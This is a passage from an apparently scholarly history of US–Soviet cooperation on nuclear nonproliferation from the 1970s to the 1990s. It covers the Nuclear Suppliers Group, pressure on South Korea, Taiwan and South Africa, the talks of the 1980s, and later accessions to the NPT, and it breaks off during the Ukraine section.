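Kissinger had earlier been dismissive of the NPT. In a secret paper in July 1974, his advisers gave him several reasons to take proliferation seriously. They thought that it would make nuclear war more likely, and that new nuclear powers would gain a "sense of greater independence" which would reduce American influence. This loss of influence is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory. Because the paper was secret, the advisers had no reason to embellish it.

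Kissinger wanted other governments to share the burden. At a staff meeting on 2 August, he said he was reluctant to have the United States "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote", when a new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries first. He decided to approach Moscow and Paris first.

The Soviet Union was easy to persuade. American officials worried that it might dislike being the only communist state in a group of American allies, and considered assuring Moscow that Soviet allies could join later. By December 1974 the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend. West Germany would come only if every important supplier did, so its attendance depended on France's.

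French officials feared that poorer countries would regard the group as a cartel, and they did not want to "gang up" on states outside the treaty. France also had sales to protect. *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar 2018) describes how France and West Germany pursued commercial and strategic interests through nuclear exports to countries such as Pakistan, Brazil and India. Washington had some leverage because it sold France highly enriched uranium, but Kissinger relied on reassurance. In April 1975 he promised that the group would decide by consensus, meet in confidence and leave existing contracts alone. The seven founding governments (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) then met in London.

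In November 1975 the suppliers agreed on guidelines. A supplier would export items on the trigger list only if the buyer promised not to make any nuclear explosive, accepted IAEA safeguards on the items and protected them from theft. The list now included technology, including the know-how for running a gas-centrifuge enrichment plant. Suppliers would show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, encourage multinational control of any they sold, and consult one another about sensitive cases. The United States had wanted suppliers to take part in running such plants as a condition of sale, but the others accepted this only as a recommendation.

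Each government applied the guidelines as its own policy, not as a treaty obligation. The guidelines also left out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered that Pakistan's purchasing network was exploiting this gap to buy electrical equipment for centrifuges.

The members argued most about how much of a buyer's nuclear industry the inspectors should see. Under *project safeguards*, inspectors check only the imported plant and the material that passes through it, so a government can accept them and still build a second plant that nobody inspects. Canada wanted *full-scope safeguards*, which cover every nuclear facility in the country. The French objected that this amounted to imposing the NPT on states that had rejected it. Kissinger's first proposals had included a similar idea to Canada's, but he would not risk losing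 France over it. The Americans therefore stayed out of the argument, and the Canadians gave way.

In 1975 the United States did not insist on comprehensive, or full-scope, safeguards for states outside the treaty, which qualifies Verdier's claim that both superpowers did. President Carter reversed the policy in 1977, and at a London meeting that year the Soviet Union and Britain proposed a draft that required full-scope safeguards. A British file, *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), records that most delegations supported the draft but the French did not. West Germany also opposed it. France talked of leaving the group, but Washington persuaded it to stay. The IAEA published the original guidelines in February 1978, partly to answer complaints about a secret cartel. The group then stopped meeting until after the Gulf War and adopted full-scope safeguards only in 1992.

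The Carnegie Endowment (2017) writes that the superpowers cooperated without interruption in running the group throughout the Cold War. This somewhat overstates their cooperation, because the group did not meet for more than a decade, although both governments kept to the guidelines. The Carnegie Endowment is right that East–West quarrels never threatened the group. The resistance came from two of America's allies. Moscow also gave up little by cooperating, since it was not yet a major exporter and already took back the spent fuel from the power reactors it sold. Stricter rules would mostly have reduced its Western competitors' sales.

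The suppliers' group is better evidence for the cartel view than the treaty is. Mexico and Sweden changed the text of the NPT, but countries that only bought nuclear technology had no say in the group's guidelines.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Because the suppliers' group could not change existing contracts, the United States also had to pressure the buyers. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, lost confidence in American protection after Nixon withdrew a division of about 20,000 troops in 1971. He started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada.

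Canada delayed its reactor sale to South Korea until the country ratified the NPT in April 1975. The United States threatened to stop nuclear fuel and equipment for South Korea and held up export loans for its second power reactor. Late in 1975 the US ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Koreans whether they were prepared to jeopardise their whole security partnership with the United States. Park's government dropped the French plant in January 1976, and France did not fight the cancellation.

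Taiwan had bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India used for its bomb. It could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than enough for one bomb. Taiwan also had a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1973 the United States stopped it from buying a larger plant in West Germany. In September 1976, after press reports of secret reprocessing, Taiwan's government promised the United States not to reprocess. The following year American officials made it shut down the reactor and dismantle the laboratory.

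Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it relied on the United States for weapons and for fuel for its power stations, and almost no other important government still recognised it. Even so, American officials suspected it of secret enrichment work in 1978, and in 1988 they had to shut down another attempt to prepare for a bomb.

The Soviet Union took no visible part in either case. It had no diplomatic relations with South Korea or Taiwan and sold them nothing, and the United States could make any threat more effectively. Neither government had much chance of turning to Moscow for help against Washington. South Korea faced North Korea, a Soviet ally, across a ceasefire line. A Soviet journalist with links to the KGB visited Taipei in 1968, when the Soviet Union and Taiwan were both enemies of Beijing, but the visit led to no nuclear supply.

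Soviet restraint towards North Korea may have made American pressure on South Korea more effective. In 1976 Moscow put off a North Korean request for a nuclear power station, according to Hungarian diplomatic records studied by the historian Balazs Szalontai. If Moscow had helped North Korea towards a bomb, American threats would probably not have stopped South Korea from seeking one. But Moscow had its own reasons to be wary of Kim Il Sung, and nothing about the delay suggests that it was trying to help Washington.

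### The test site in the Kalahari

South Africa is the best case for collusion. It had an enrichment plant closed to inspectors and was drilling shafts for an underground nuclear test at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that a Soviet satellite found the site around the start of August 1977. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) recounts that within days Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear power from emerging. He sent similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany.

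Washington seems not to have known about the test site before the warning. On 8 August, in *South African Nuclear Development*, the acting secretary of state, Warren Christopher (1977), told Carter that there was no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else. Two days later Christopher sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev that asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout. The History News Network says that the Americans appear to have had similar satellite pictures already. If so, perhaps nobody had examined them closely, but Carter's senior advisers did not know about the site.

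By 13 August the Americans had their own intelligence. In a State Department memorandum, *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, Philip Farley (1977) judged that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility. He proposed asking for an immediate inspection and ending all American nuclear cooperation if South Africa refused. He wanted France to join the demand because it was the main supplier of equipment for South Africa's nuclear power programme. He also wanted to talk to the Israelis so that they would do nothing to associate themselves with South Africa. He gave the Soviet Union a smaller role. The United States would tell Moscow that it took the warning seriously and ask it to do nothing for a week that might interfere.

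The Soviet news agency TASS had prompted that request by publishing the accusation on 8 August and claiming that the United States, other NATO countries and Israel had helped South Africa to develop the bomb. A conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on 22 August. Jean-Marie Soutou, the senior official of the French foreign ministry, told American diplomats that Moscow liked to leave its "visiting card" at such meetings and wanted to impress African governments. But he also thought that the Soviets were very concerned about a South African test, according to the U.S. Embassy in Paris's *Discussions with GOF on Possible South African Nuclear Test* (1977). Both motives seem real, since Moscow had first written privately to Carter, which gained it nothing in Lagos.

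France agreed to give a parallel warning, though Soutou said that only the French president could decide whether to join an inspection. He called French nuclear help to South Africa "modest" and thought West Germany's supplies to the enrichment plant were more important. On 18 August the American ambassador, William Bowdler, warned South Africa on Carter's behalf that a nuclear explosion would have the "most serious consequences" for its relations with the United States. Britain prepared its own representations, and *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), from the Foreign Office's files, mentions a stormy meeting at which South African officials denied everything. The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with South Africa, so it could not deliver a warning itself.

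Washington soon asked for less. On 19 August it told Bowdler not to push the South Africans into an "intransigent position" over the inspection and to accept their word for the time being, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977). It wanted assurances that South Africa neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that no test would take place. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable to Tokyo, explains part of the hurry. Washington was also trying to hold off demands for extreme measures against South Africa, which would be harder if South Africa gave no public assurance.

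On 23 August, Carter (1977) announced in *The President's News Conference* that South Africa had given all three assurances. His intelligence agencies had little faith in them. The day before, Zbigniew Brzezinski (1977) had passed on their conclusion in *Information Items* that no credible Western threat would deter South Africa from testing once it had decided to. Within days, the South African finance minister, Owen Horwood, said that his country reserved the right to use its nuclear potential for non-peaceful purposes. The foreign minister contradicted him, and Horwood said he had only been protesting against outside interference, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. faces red after nuclear warning*.

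South Africa abandoned the site and did not test. The agencies had assumed it could test within weeks, but South African officials later said the device they meant to try out in 1977 had no uranium core, because the enrichment plant had not yet produced enough material. The pressure therefore probably stopped a rehearsal and made a later real test at Vastrap much riskier.

The pressure did not stop South Africa from building nuclear weapons. In November 1977 the UN Security Council, with American and Soviet votes, imposed an arms embargo on South Africa and forbade any help with nuclear weapons, though it acted more in response to the country's treatment of black opponents than to the Kalahari affair. France kept its contract to supply two power reactors. Eight months after the discovery of the Kalahari test site, American analysts still did not know what South Africa intended. In September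 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic. Experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test, perhaps an Israeli one with South African help (National Security Archive, 2016). Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* reports that South Africa built six bombs during the 1980s. South Africa destroyed them before it joined the treaty.

In August 1977 Soutou guessed that South Africa wanted what Israel had, a deterrent without the political damage of a test. The American envoy briefing him disagreed, because the preparations at the test site looked too advanced. South Africa may well have meant to test at the time, but it ended up with a deterrent without a test, as Soutou had guessed.

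### Which cases support the theory

The table sorts the five states by how the superpowers treated them.

| State | Treatment | Who applied pressure, and with what | The Soviet Union | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | Joint coercion | Western governments, with warnings about relations and nuclear supply | Gave the warning and accused the West in public | No test, but six bombs later |
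| South Korea, 1975–76 | Coercion of a client | United States and Canada, with fuel, loans and the alliance | Stood aside | Dropped the reprocessing plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–77 | Coercion of a client | United States, with fuel and arms | Stood aside | Shut the reactor and laboratory |
| Israel, 1968–69 | Toleration | United States, which did not use its aircraft sales | Refused weapons to Egypt | Kept undeclared weapons |
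| India, 1974 | Toleration | Canada, by ending nuclear aid | Did not criticise, and later sold heavy water | No second test until 1998 |

The South African case supports the theory most directly. The superpowers consulted in private about a particular country, and the Soviet Union gave the United States information that it had lacked and then acted on. "Joint" is still a strong word for the pressure on South Africa, because only Western governments applied it, and they hoped Moscow would keep quiet. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is better evidence of sustained cooperation. The two governments met regularly in the group for three years, followed the same rules and, by 1977, wanted the same stricter ones.

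The cases of South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory, which predicts that each superpower will deal with its own clients. Moscow did something similar when it sold Libya a reactor in the year Libya ratified the treaty. But American pressure alone also explains the South Korean and Taiwanese cases, and more simply, because the United States would have had every reason to stop both programmes even if the Soviet Union had never signed.

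Israel and India are both evidence against the theory, Israel more so because Washington had strong leverage over it and chose not to use it. Neither case refutes the theory outright, which would require one superpower to defend a state against a serious attempt by the other to disarm it. But the theory also holds that ignoring a spoiler is risky because its neighbours may follow. Egypt stayed out of the treaty because of Israel, and Pakistan sped up its own programme after India's test.

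The two governments that gave in to the pressure were those that depended most on the United States. South Africa had no superpower security guarantee to lose and had built its own enrichment plant, so even a warning backed by Washington, Moscow and Paris could only persuade it to keep its bombs hidden.

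## 1980–1988: nonproliferation talks while relations were bad

In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Relations worsened after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Anatoly Torkunov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington at the time, recalls in Orlov and Semenov's *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2021) that American acquaintances left their doors open when he visited so that their secretaries could see and hear the conversation.

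In the early 1980s the two governments kept meeting to discuss how to keep the bomb from other countries, even though their general relations were bad. This makes the period a useful test of whether general relations or cooperation on nonproliferation mattered more to other states. For much of the 1970s both were fairly good, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Agreement on rules, disagreement on countries

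Accounts differ on when the regular talks began. Potter (2009) describes consultations every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, while newspapers at the time dated the talks from December 1982. A December 1981 cable from Secretary of State Alexander Haig to Moscow, now in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear – Soviet Union* folder, helps explain the difference. It mentions earlier regular contacts in Moscow and at the IAEA in Vienna, whereas the newspapers were counting a new series of separate meetings.

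According to the cable, Soviet officials proposed in February 1981, a month after Reagan took office, to bring more states into the treaty, tighten export controls and strengthen the IAEA. They later complained that the Americans had been slow to answer. They also suggested reviving the London suppliers' group. The Soviet Union was readier to cooperate on this than the United States, which opposed a formal revival because it expected poorer countries to complain of discrimination.

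Haig also explained in his cable where cooperation stopped. Both governments wanted better inspections, and neither wanted the IAEA to put technology transfer ahead of inspections. But their interests diverged in "specific problem country cases". The Soviet Union was Libya's main nuclear supplier, would not put much pressure on India, and could have done more to bring Cuba into the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. This is a problem for the collusion theory, which requires the superpowers to agree about particular countries as well as general rules.

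### The meetings from 1982 to 1985

William Potter's *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* (1985) lists the first five rounds in a note. The table shows them alongside the state of the main arms talks.

| Round | Place | Talks on the superpowers' own nuclear missiles |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | Washington | Under way in Geneva |
| June 1983 | Moscow | Under way, with mixed results |
| February 1984 | Vienna | Stopped since late 1983 |
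| November 1984 | Moscow | Still stopped |
| April 1985 | Helsinki | New talks since March |

Richard Kennedy, an ambassador-at-large who also represented the United States at the IAEA, led the American side. His counterpart at Helsinki was Andranik Petrosyants, head of the Soviet atomic energy committee. On 15 June 1983, while the second round was going on in Moscow, Secretary of State George Shultz briefed Reagan on his discussions with the Soviet ambassador. Those discussions had achieved "essentially nothing" on Afghanistan, Poland and Central America, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

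That November the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles because NATO had begun to deploy new ones in Western Europe. In January 1984 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said the deployment had "blasted away" those talks, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Talks 'blasted away' by missiles*. The nonproliferation delegations met in Vienna a month later. By their fourth round, all other negotiations on nuclear weapons had been suspended for nearly a year, The Press' *U.S.-Russia for N-talks* (1984) reported.

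An October 1982 cable in the same Reagan Library folder gives Washington's proposed agenda for the first round. After each side had reviewed its own policy, one working group would discuss inspections and international plutonium storage, and another would discuss export controls, including those on dual-use goods. The agenda named no country other than the two superpowers. Potter reports that the talks did cover particular countries, and before the November 1984 round an American official expected Argentina, Brazil and South Africa to come up.

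The results we can trace all concern rules. In November 1982 and January 1983 the Soviet Union attended unpublicised meetings of nuclear exporters and supported an American proposal to close gaps in the controls on gas-centrifuge technology. It also opened some of its civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors under an agreement of February 1985. The United States had already done this, partly to answer the complaint that only states without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections. The October 1982 cable lists the Soviet inspection plan as a topic, but Moscow had offered it before the first round of talks, so the talks cannot have prompted the offer.

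The two governments did not announce the series of talks until November 1984, when they also agreed to meet every six months. The secrecy fits Coe and Vaynman's definition of collusion, but the public hostility between the governments could also explain it. Reagan was publicly calling the Soviet Union an evil empire, and Soviet newspapers were accusing his government of breaking its international obligations. Potter sees signs in the Soviet press of 1984 that officials in Moscow were arguing over whether to cooperate with Washington on the coming review conference.

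### Israel's credentials at the IAEA

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards. Arab governments then tried to suspend Israel from the agency. In his December 1981 cable, Haig told the American ambassador to raise this with Gromyko, because Washington thought such political disputes might eventually make the agency less effective.

The appeal failed. At the agency's General Conference in September 1982, a motion to suspend Israel fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The conference then voted by 41 to 39 to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation, which required only a simple majority. The Soviet bloc voted with the Arab states, and the vote was so close that Soviet help would have changed the result. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the IAEA while it reconsidered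 its membership.

This could have done serious damage, since the United States paid about a quarter of the agency's budget and the treaty depended on the agency's inspectors. But five weeks later, the United States proposed the first round of separate talks with Moscow and put its reassessment of the IAEA on the agenda for the opening session. The delegations met in December. The United States returned to the agency in February 1983, after the agency's director general, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

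Moscow had an obvious interest in an American return, because it valued the inspections too. It is much less clear that Moscow helped bring the return about, since Blix's assurance gave Washington what it had publicly asked for. The episode is better evidence of how the two governments ranked their interests. The Soviet Union would risk harming the IAEA to please its Arab friends, but neither government let the quarrel stop their cooperation on safeguards.

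### The 1985 review conference

The treaty's parties hold a review conference every five years. The second, in 1980, ended without a substantive final declaration, and the American and Soviet governments wanted to avoid another failure. Kennedy said in Helsinki that the talks there were meant to "harmonize if possible" the two governments' positions before the next conference, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Non-Proliferation Treaty Talks End on Successful Note*.

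That conference opened in Geneva on 27 August 1985. Its most dangerous issue was a ban on all nuclear tests, which many non-nuclear members thought the nuclear powers owed them under Article VI. Reagan opposed such a ban for the time being. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had just announced that his country would stop testing for five months, a move the American embassy in Moscow called a public relations effort. The Soviet Union could therefore have sided with the non-nuclear states and left the United States nearly isolated.

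William Epstein, a disarmament expert who wrote about the conference for the Canadian group Science for Peace, reports that the Soviet delegation wanted to avoid a vote because of its policy of solidarity with Washington on nonproliferation. Alfonso García Robles of Mexico and Lewis Dunn of the United States then negotiated a compromise. The final document recorded that most members regretted the lack of a test ban and wanted negotiations to resume, and that certain states disagreed. The conference adopted it by consensus.

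At the 1985 NPT Review Conference, the Soviet government gave up a chance to embarrass the United States on an issue that it was exploiting everywhere else. This is the best evidence from the decade that the nonproliferation talks mattered. *The 1985 NPT Review Conference* (1986), an internal CIA assessment, concluded that American–Soviet cooperation had "contributed significantly" to the consensus.

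The agency also credited the absence of the tension between rich and poor countries that had nearly deadlocked the 1980 conference. American analysts had expected this improvement before the conference. CIA's *The 1985 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (1985) noted that the preparatory meetings had been fairly free of political disputes, and that countries no longer felt as much urgency to replace fossil fuels. They therefore had less reason to fight over access to nuclear technology. Superpower cooperation may have rescued the 1985 conference, but conditions were already easier than in 1980.

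*Fragile consensus on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the consensus a compromise to avoid confrontation that hid members' lack of enthusiasm for the treaty. If the superpowers had quarrelled in Geneva, the conference would probably have ended without a declaration. An earlier conference had ended that way, and members had not left the treaty after it.

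### Argentina and Pakistan

In War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, Potter and Sarah Bidgood describe American–Soviet cooperation on nonproliferation as largely unaffected by the political tensions around it. That seems right about the meetings, but it is less true of how each government dealt with countries whose friendship it wanted.

From March 1980, American law barred nuclear exports to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their plants. Argentina did not accept them and was secretly building an enrichment plant. The Soviet Union nevertheless sold it heavy water and agreed to enrich uranium for it. Argentina had become an important source of grain for the Soviet Union after Carter's embargo. Potter cites an Argentine newspaper report that five tons of Soviet heavy water had arrived by January 1981, nine months before the safeguards agreement covering it took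 effect. Soviet writers on proliferation criticised Brazil's nuclear deal with West Germany but said little about Argentina.

This partly answers Vaynman's question about whether Argentina ever turned to Moscow as a supplier. It also counts against the collusion theory, as the American and Canadian sales to Romania did. But Washington was not very firm either, because in 1983 the Reagan administration approved a sale of heavy water to Argentina too.

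Pakistan was a much more serious case. In April 1979 Carter cut off most American aid because Pakistan was importing equipment for a uranium-enrichment plant. Eight months later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons going to the Afghan resistance. Hal Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald, quotes Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, as saying of Pakistan's nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being."

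In December 1981 Congress allowed Reagan to waive the ban on aid to Pakistan for six years. Pakistan received a package worth $3.2 billion and bought forty F-16 fighters. In his cable to Moscow that month, Haig sought Soviet help with Libya and Cuba, but on Pakistan he gave the ambassador only an answer to use if the Soviets raised the subject. The ambassador was to say that the United States wanted safeguards on all of Pakistan's plants and was not supplying it with nuclear goods.

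In 1985 Congress tightened the terms with the Pressler amendment, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear explosive device. This test was much easier to pass than the original one, since Pakistan could enrich uranium and make components without technically possessing a bomb. Reagan certified three times. In 1987 the US authorities arrested a man trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges, and Reagan waived the penalty for that too. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President George H. W. Bush certified once more that autumn, then refused in October 1990, and most aid stopped.

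The timing suggests that the Afghan war had protected Pakistan from sanctions, but American intelligence also had stronger evidence of a finished bomb by 1990, which could also explain the timing. Brands suspects that Rabinowitz and Miller overstate how far Washington still opposed the programme. Pakistan did not test a bomb in the 1980s, but it crossed other American limits, including the 5 per cent limit on uranium enrichment in Reagan's 1984 warning.

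Export controls still made Pakistan's programme harder. According to an American assessment from before the 1985 conference, held in the National Security Archive, Pakistan and Argentina could no longer buy complete equipment and had to buy "components of components" to build their own. Soviet support for controls on centrifuge parts therefore hindered Pakistan while American aid was keeping its government strong. Because of the war in Afghanistan, the United States would have had to give up far more to stop Pakistan, and it was unwilling to do so.

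### Who joined the treaty

Twenty-seven states joined the NPT from 1980 to 1988, including North Yemen, which no longer exists. We count each state from the date it first deposited a ratification or accession.

| Years | General relations | Separate nonproliferation talks | States that joined |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1980–82 | Bad | None until December 1982 | 8 |
| 1983–85 | Bad until late 1985 | Regular | 12 |
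| 1986–88 | Improving | Regular | 7 |

The middle period, with bad relations and regular talks, has the most new members, and the last period has the fewest. If adherence followed general relations, the last period should have the most. This pattern is only weak support for the narrow channel. Eight of the twelve joined in 1985, seven of them before the review conference: Seychelles, Brunei, Kiribati, Guinea, Bhutan, Antigua and Barbuda, and Belize. None of these seven could have built a bomb. Five had become independent within the previous ten years, so they had not had long to join. The conference gave American and Soviet diplomats a reason to seek new members, and these were easy to find.

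Only three of the twenty-seven had seriously explored nuclear weapons or soon would: Egypt, North Korea and Spain. Egypt joined in 1981, before the separate talks began. At the time it wanted American reactors. North Korea joined in 1985 to get Soviet power reactors, and its case fits the collusion theory best. Spain joined in 1987, the year after it entered the European Community, whose other members except France already belonged to the treaty. Saudi Arabia, which had no weapons programme, joined in 1988 under American pressure after it bought Chinese missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. Three of these four governments wanted something from a particular superpower, and would have wanted it whether or not American and Soviet officials were meeting twice a year.

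Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had, or were building, nuclear plants that inspectors could not enter. None of the six joined the treaty in these years. The talks could make it harder for them to buy equipment, but stronger pressure would have risked grain from Argentina, influence in India or the supply route through Pakistan. Neither superpower was willing to take those risks during a Cold War crisis.

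## 1989–1998: the accessions after the Cold War

Three of the six countries that closed some of their nuclear plants to inspectors in the 1980s joined the treaty in the next decade: South Africa in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) counts fifty-one states that joined during the 1990s, most of them before May 1995, when the members made the treaty permanent. The Soviet Union had lost its allies and then, in December 1991, broke up. The treaty still gained members faster than it had in the 1980s, which is evidence against the idea that nonproliferation needed two superpowers to enforce it.

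Many of the new members don't help explain why states joined. About twenty were successor states of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia, and several others were small island states. The table lists ten whose decisions mattered more, because they had nuclear weapons on their soil or were suspected of wanting them. The dates come from Overheid.nl's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database.

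| Group | State | Joined | Nuclear position | Political change at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers | China | March 1992 | Own arsenal | None |
| | France | August 1992 | Own arsenal | None |
| Soviet successors | Belarus | July 1993 | Soviet missiles | Independence, 1991 |
| | Kazakhstan | February 1994 | Soviet missiles and test site | Independence, 1991 |
| | Ukraine | December 1994 | Soviet missiles and bombers | Independence, 1991 |
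| Holdouts | South Africa | July 1991 | Six bombs, since dismantled | New president, 1989 |
| | Argentina | February 1995 | Enrichment plant | Civilian rule, 1983 |
| | Chile | May 1995 | Research reactors | Civilian rule, 1990 |
| | Brazil | September 1998 | Enrichment plants | Civilian rule, 1985 |
| Former Soviet partner | Algeria | January 1995 | Chinese-built reactor | Army takeover, 1992 |

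### France and China

France and China joined as nuclear-weapon states, so they kept their weapons but accepted the treaty's limits on nuclear exports and assistance. Their accessions therefore mattered mainly because both were nuclear suppliers.

France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member, and in June 1991 it announced that it would join. Craig and colleagues quote a newspaper report from that month, according to which staying out had "lost its usefulness as a symbol of France's political independence". They cite no specific American threat or offer to Paris, so the French case is weak evidence of American pressure.

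The evidence is stronger in China's case. The United States imposed sanctions over Chinese sales of sensitive technology to Pakistan and Iran, and made nuclear cooperation conditional on China joining the treaty. The Chinese government also wanted to reassure countries that had begun to see it as a threat. But China did not become a careful exporter immediately after joining. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese company sold Pakistan's enrichment laboratory thousands of ring magnets for its centrifuges.

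### South Africa

F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and soon ordered the country's six bombs dismantled. By then the military threat his predecessors had cited was disappearing. Under a December 1988 agreement that American and Soviet diplomats had helped broker, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and South Africa was giving up Namibia. De Klerk was also preparing to negotiate an end to white rule and wanted to end his country's isolation. Some of his critics suspect he did not want a black government to inherit the bomb.

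According to Verdier, American diplomacy played an important part in this decision, but the timing makes it hard to tell how large a part. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the treaty, which looks like a reward for joining. But the law that had imposed the sanctions tied their removal to steps such as freeing Nelson Mandela and repealing apartheid laws, and joining the treaty was not one of the conditions.

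South Africa's neighbours joined at about the same time: Mozambique in September 1990, Zambia and Tanzania in May 1991, and Zimbabwe in September 1991. The South African government had said in 1990 that it would join if other states in the region did. That sounds like the exchange of promises that the grand bargain predicts, except that none of these neighbours could have built a bomb, so their promises hardly made South Africa safer. Their promises probably made it easier for de Klerk to present the decision at home as something other than surrender.

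### Argentina, Brazil and Chile

Craig and colleagues' strongest evidence about individual countries comes from South America. Julio Carasales, an Argentine diplomat, attributed Argentina's accession to the end of the two blocs, the treaty's new standing as a norm backed by the dominant power, and "strong pressure" from Washington. The historian Carlo Patti attributes Brazil's decision above all to international pressure and the promise of closer relations with the United States. A senior Brazilian official recalled that the Cold War had given countries like his some room for manoeuvre, and that this room had vanished.

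The Argentine government gave a different account. The UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 23 February 1995 from the Permanent Representative of Argentina* (1995) describes joining the treaty as the "culmination of a process" begun more than a decade earlier. The dates support this claim, even though governments like to present their decisions as their own. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and their new presidents began letting each other visit their nuclear plants. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint inspection agency and agreed to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material.

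By the end of 1991, Argentina and Brazil had accepted most of what the treaty would require. Argentina joined it a little over three years later, and Brazil took nearly seven. American pressure therefore explains why they joined the NPT much better than why they did not build a bomb. Chile had less to give up and joined three months after Argentina.

The two countries may never have wanted a bomb very much. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." He served under a military government, so this view was not limited to the civilians who followed. But his navy was developing uranium enrichment at the time, officially to fuel submarines, which is an example of hedging.

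### Algeria and the loss of a Soviet partner

Algeria had bought its weapons from the Soviet Union for decades, but its suspicious reactor came from China, so the loss of its Soviet patron may not explain why it joined the treaty. After American intelligence discovered the reactor and newspapers reported it in 1991, Algeria agreed to IAEA inspections. It joined the treaty three years after accepting safeguards on the reactor. In *Algeria Accedes to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the IAEA welcomed the timing, shortly before the conference that would decide the treaty's future.

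Outside pressure on Algeria began with a discovery by American intelligence, and we cannot tell whether Soviet protection would have weakened that pressure. Cuba is a clearer case because it lost far more than Algeria when Soviet aid ended, yet did not join the treaty until 2002.

### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Joins Nonproliferation Treaty* reports that Ukraine had 176 missiles and around 1,800 warheads. This made Ukraine the third-largest nuclear power on paper, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles. Ukraine might eventually have replaced the controls, but it had no plant for making or servicing warheads.

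Washington and Moscow both wanted Russia to be the only nuclear successor to the Soviet Union. Ukraine had said before independence that it meant to be free of nuclear weapons, a popular position after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In February 1992 it was on a British government list of states that had said they would join the treaty (UK Parliament, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). In May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol in Lisbon promising to join in the shortest possible time.

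Belarus and Kazakhstan kept this promise without much argument, but Ukraine's parliament hesitated. Its members wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads and protection from Russia, whose parliament claimed the Ukrainian port of Sevastopol in July 1993. That September the Russian and Ukrainian presidents reached an agreement at Massandra in Crimea, but it collapsed within days. Russia had plenty of leverage, since it supplied most of Ukraine's gas and all its reactor fuel, but Ukraine did not trust Russia to keep its side of a deal.

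American officials then joined the talks. On 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia for dismantling, at least 200 of them in the first ten months. In the same period, Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to help pay for this, to be deducted from later American payments for uranium from Russian warheads. It also promised Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle the missiles. In private letters, Ukraine agreed to finish by June 1996, and Russia agreed to cancel some Ukrainian debt in return for the short-range weapons it had already removed from Ukraine.

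The agreement tied warheads to fuel shipments, so each country could stop if the other did, and neither had to trust the other very far. It left open the question of Ukraine's protection. According to *NPT and East Europe* (1994), a report by the anti-nuclear group WISE, Ukraine's parliament insisted on an international accord guaranteeing the country's security as a condition of joining the NPT. It also wanted Ukraine to keep ownership of its nuclear materials other than the warheads.

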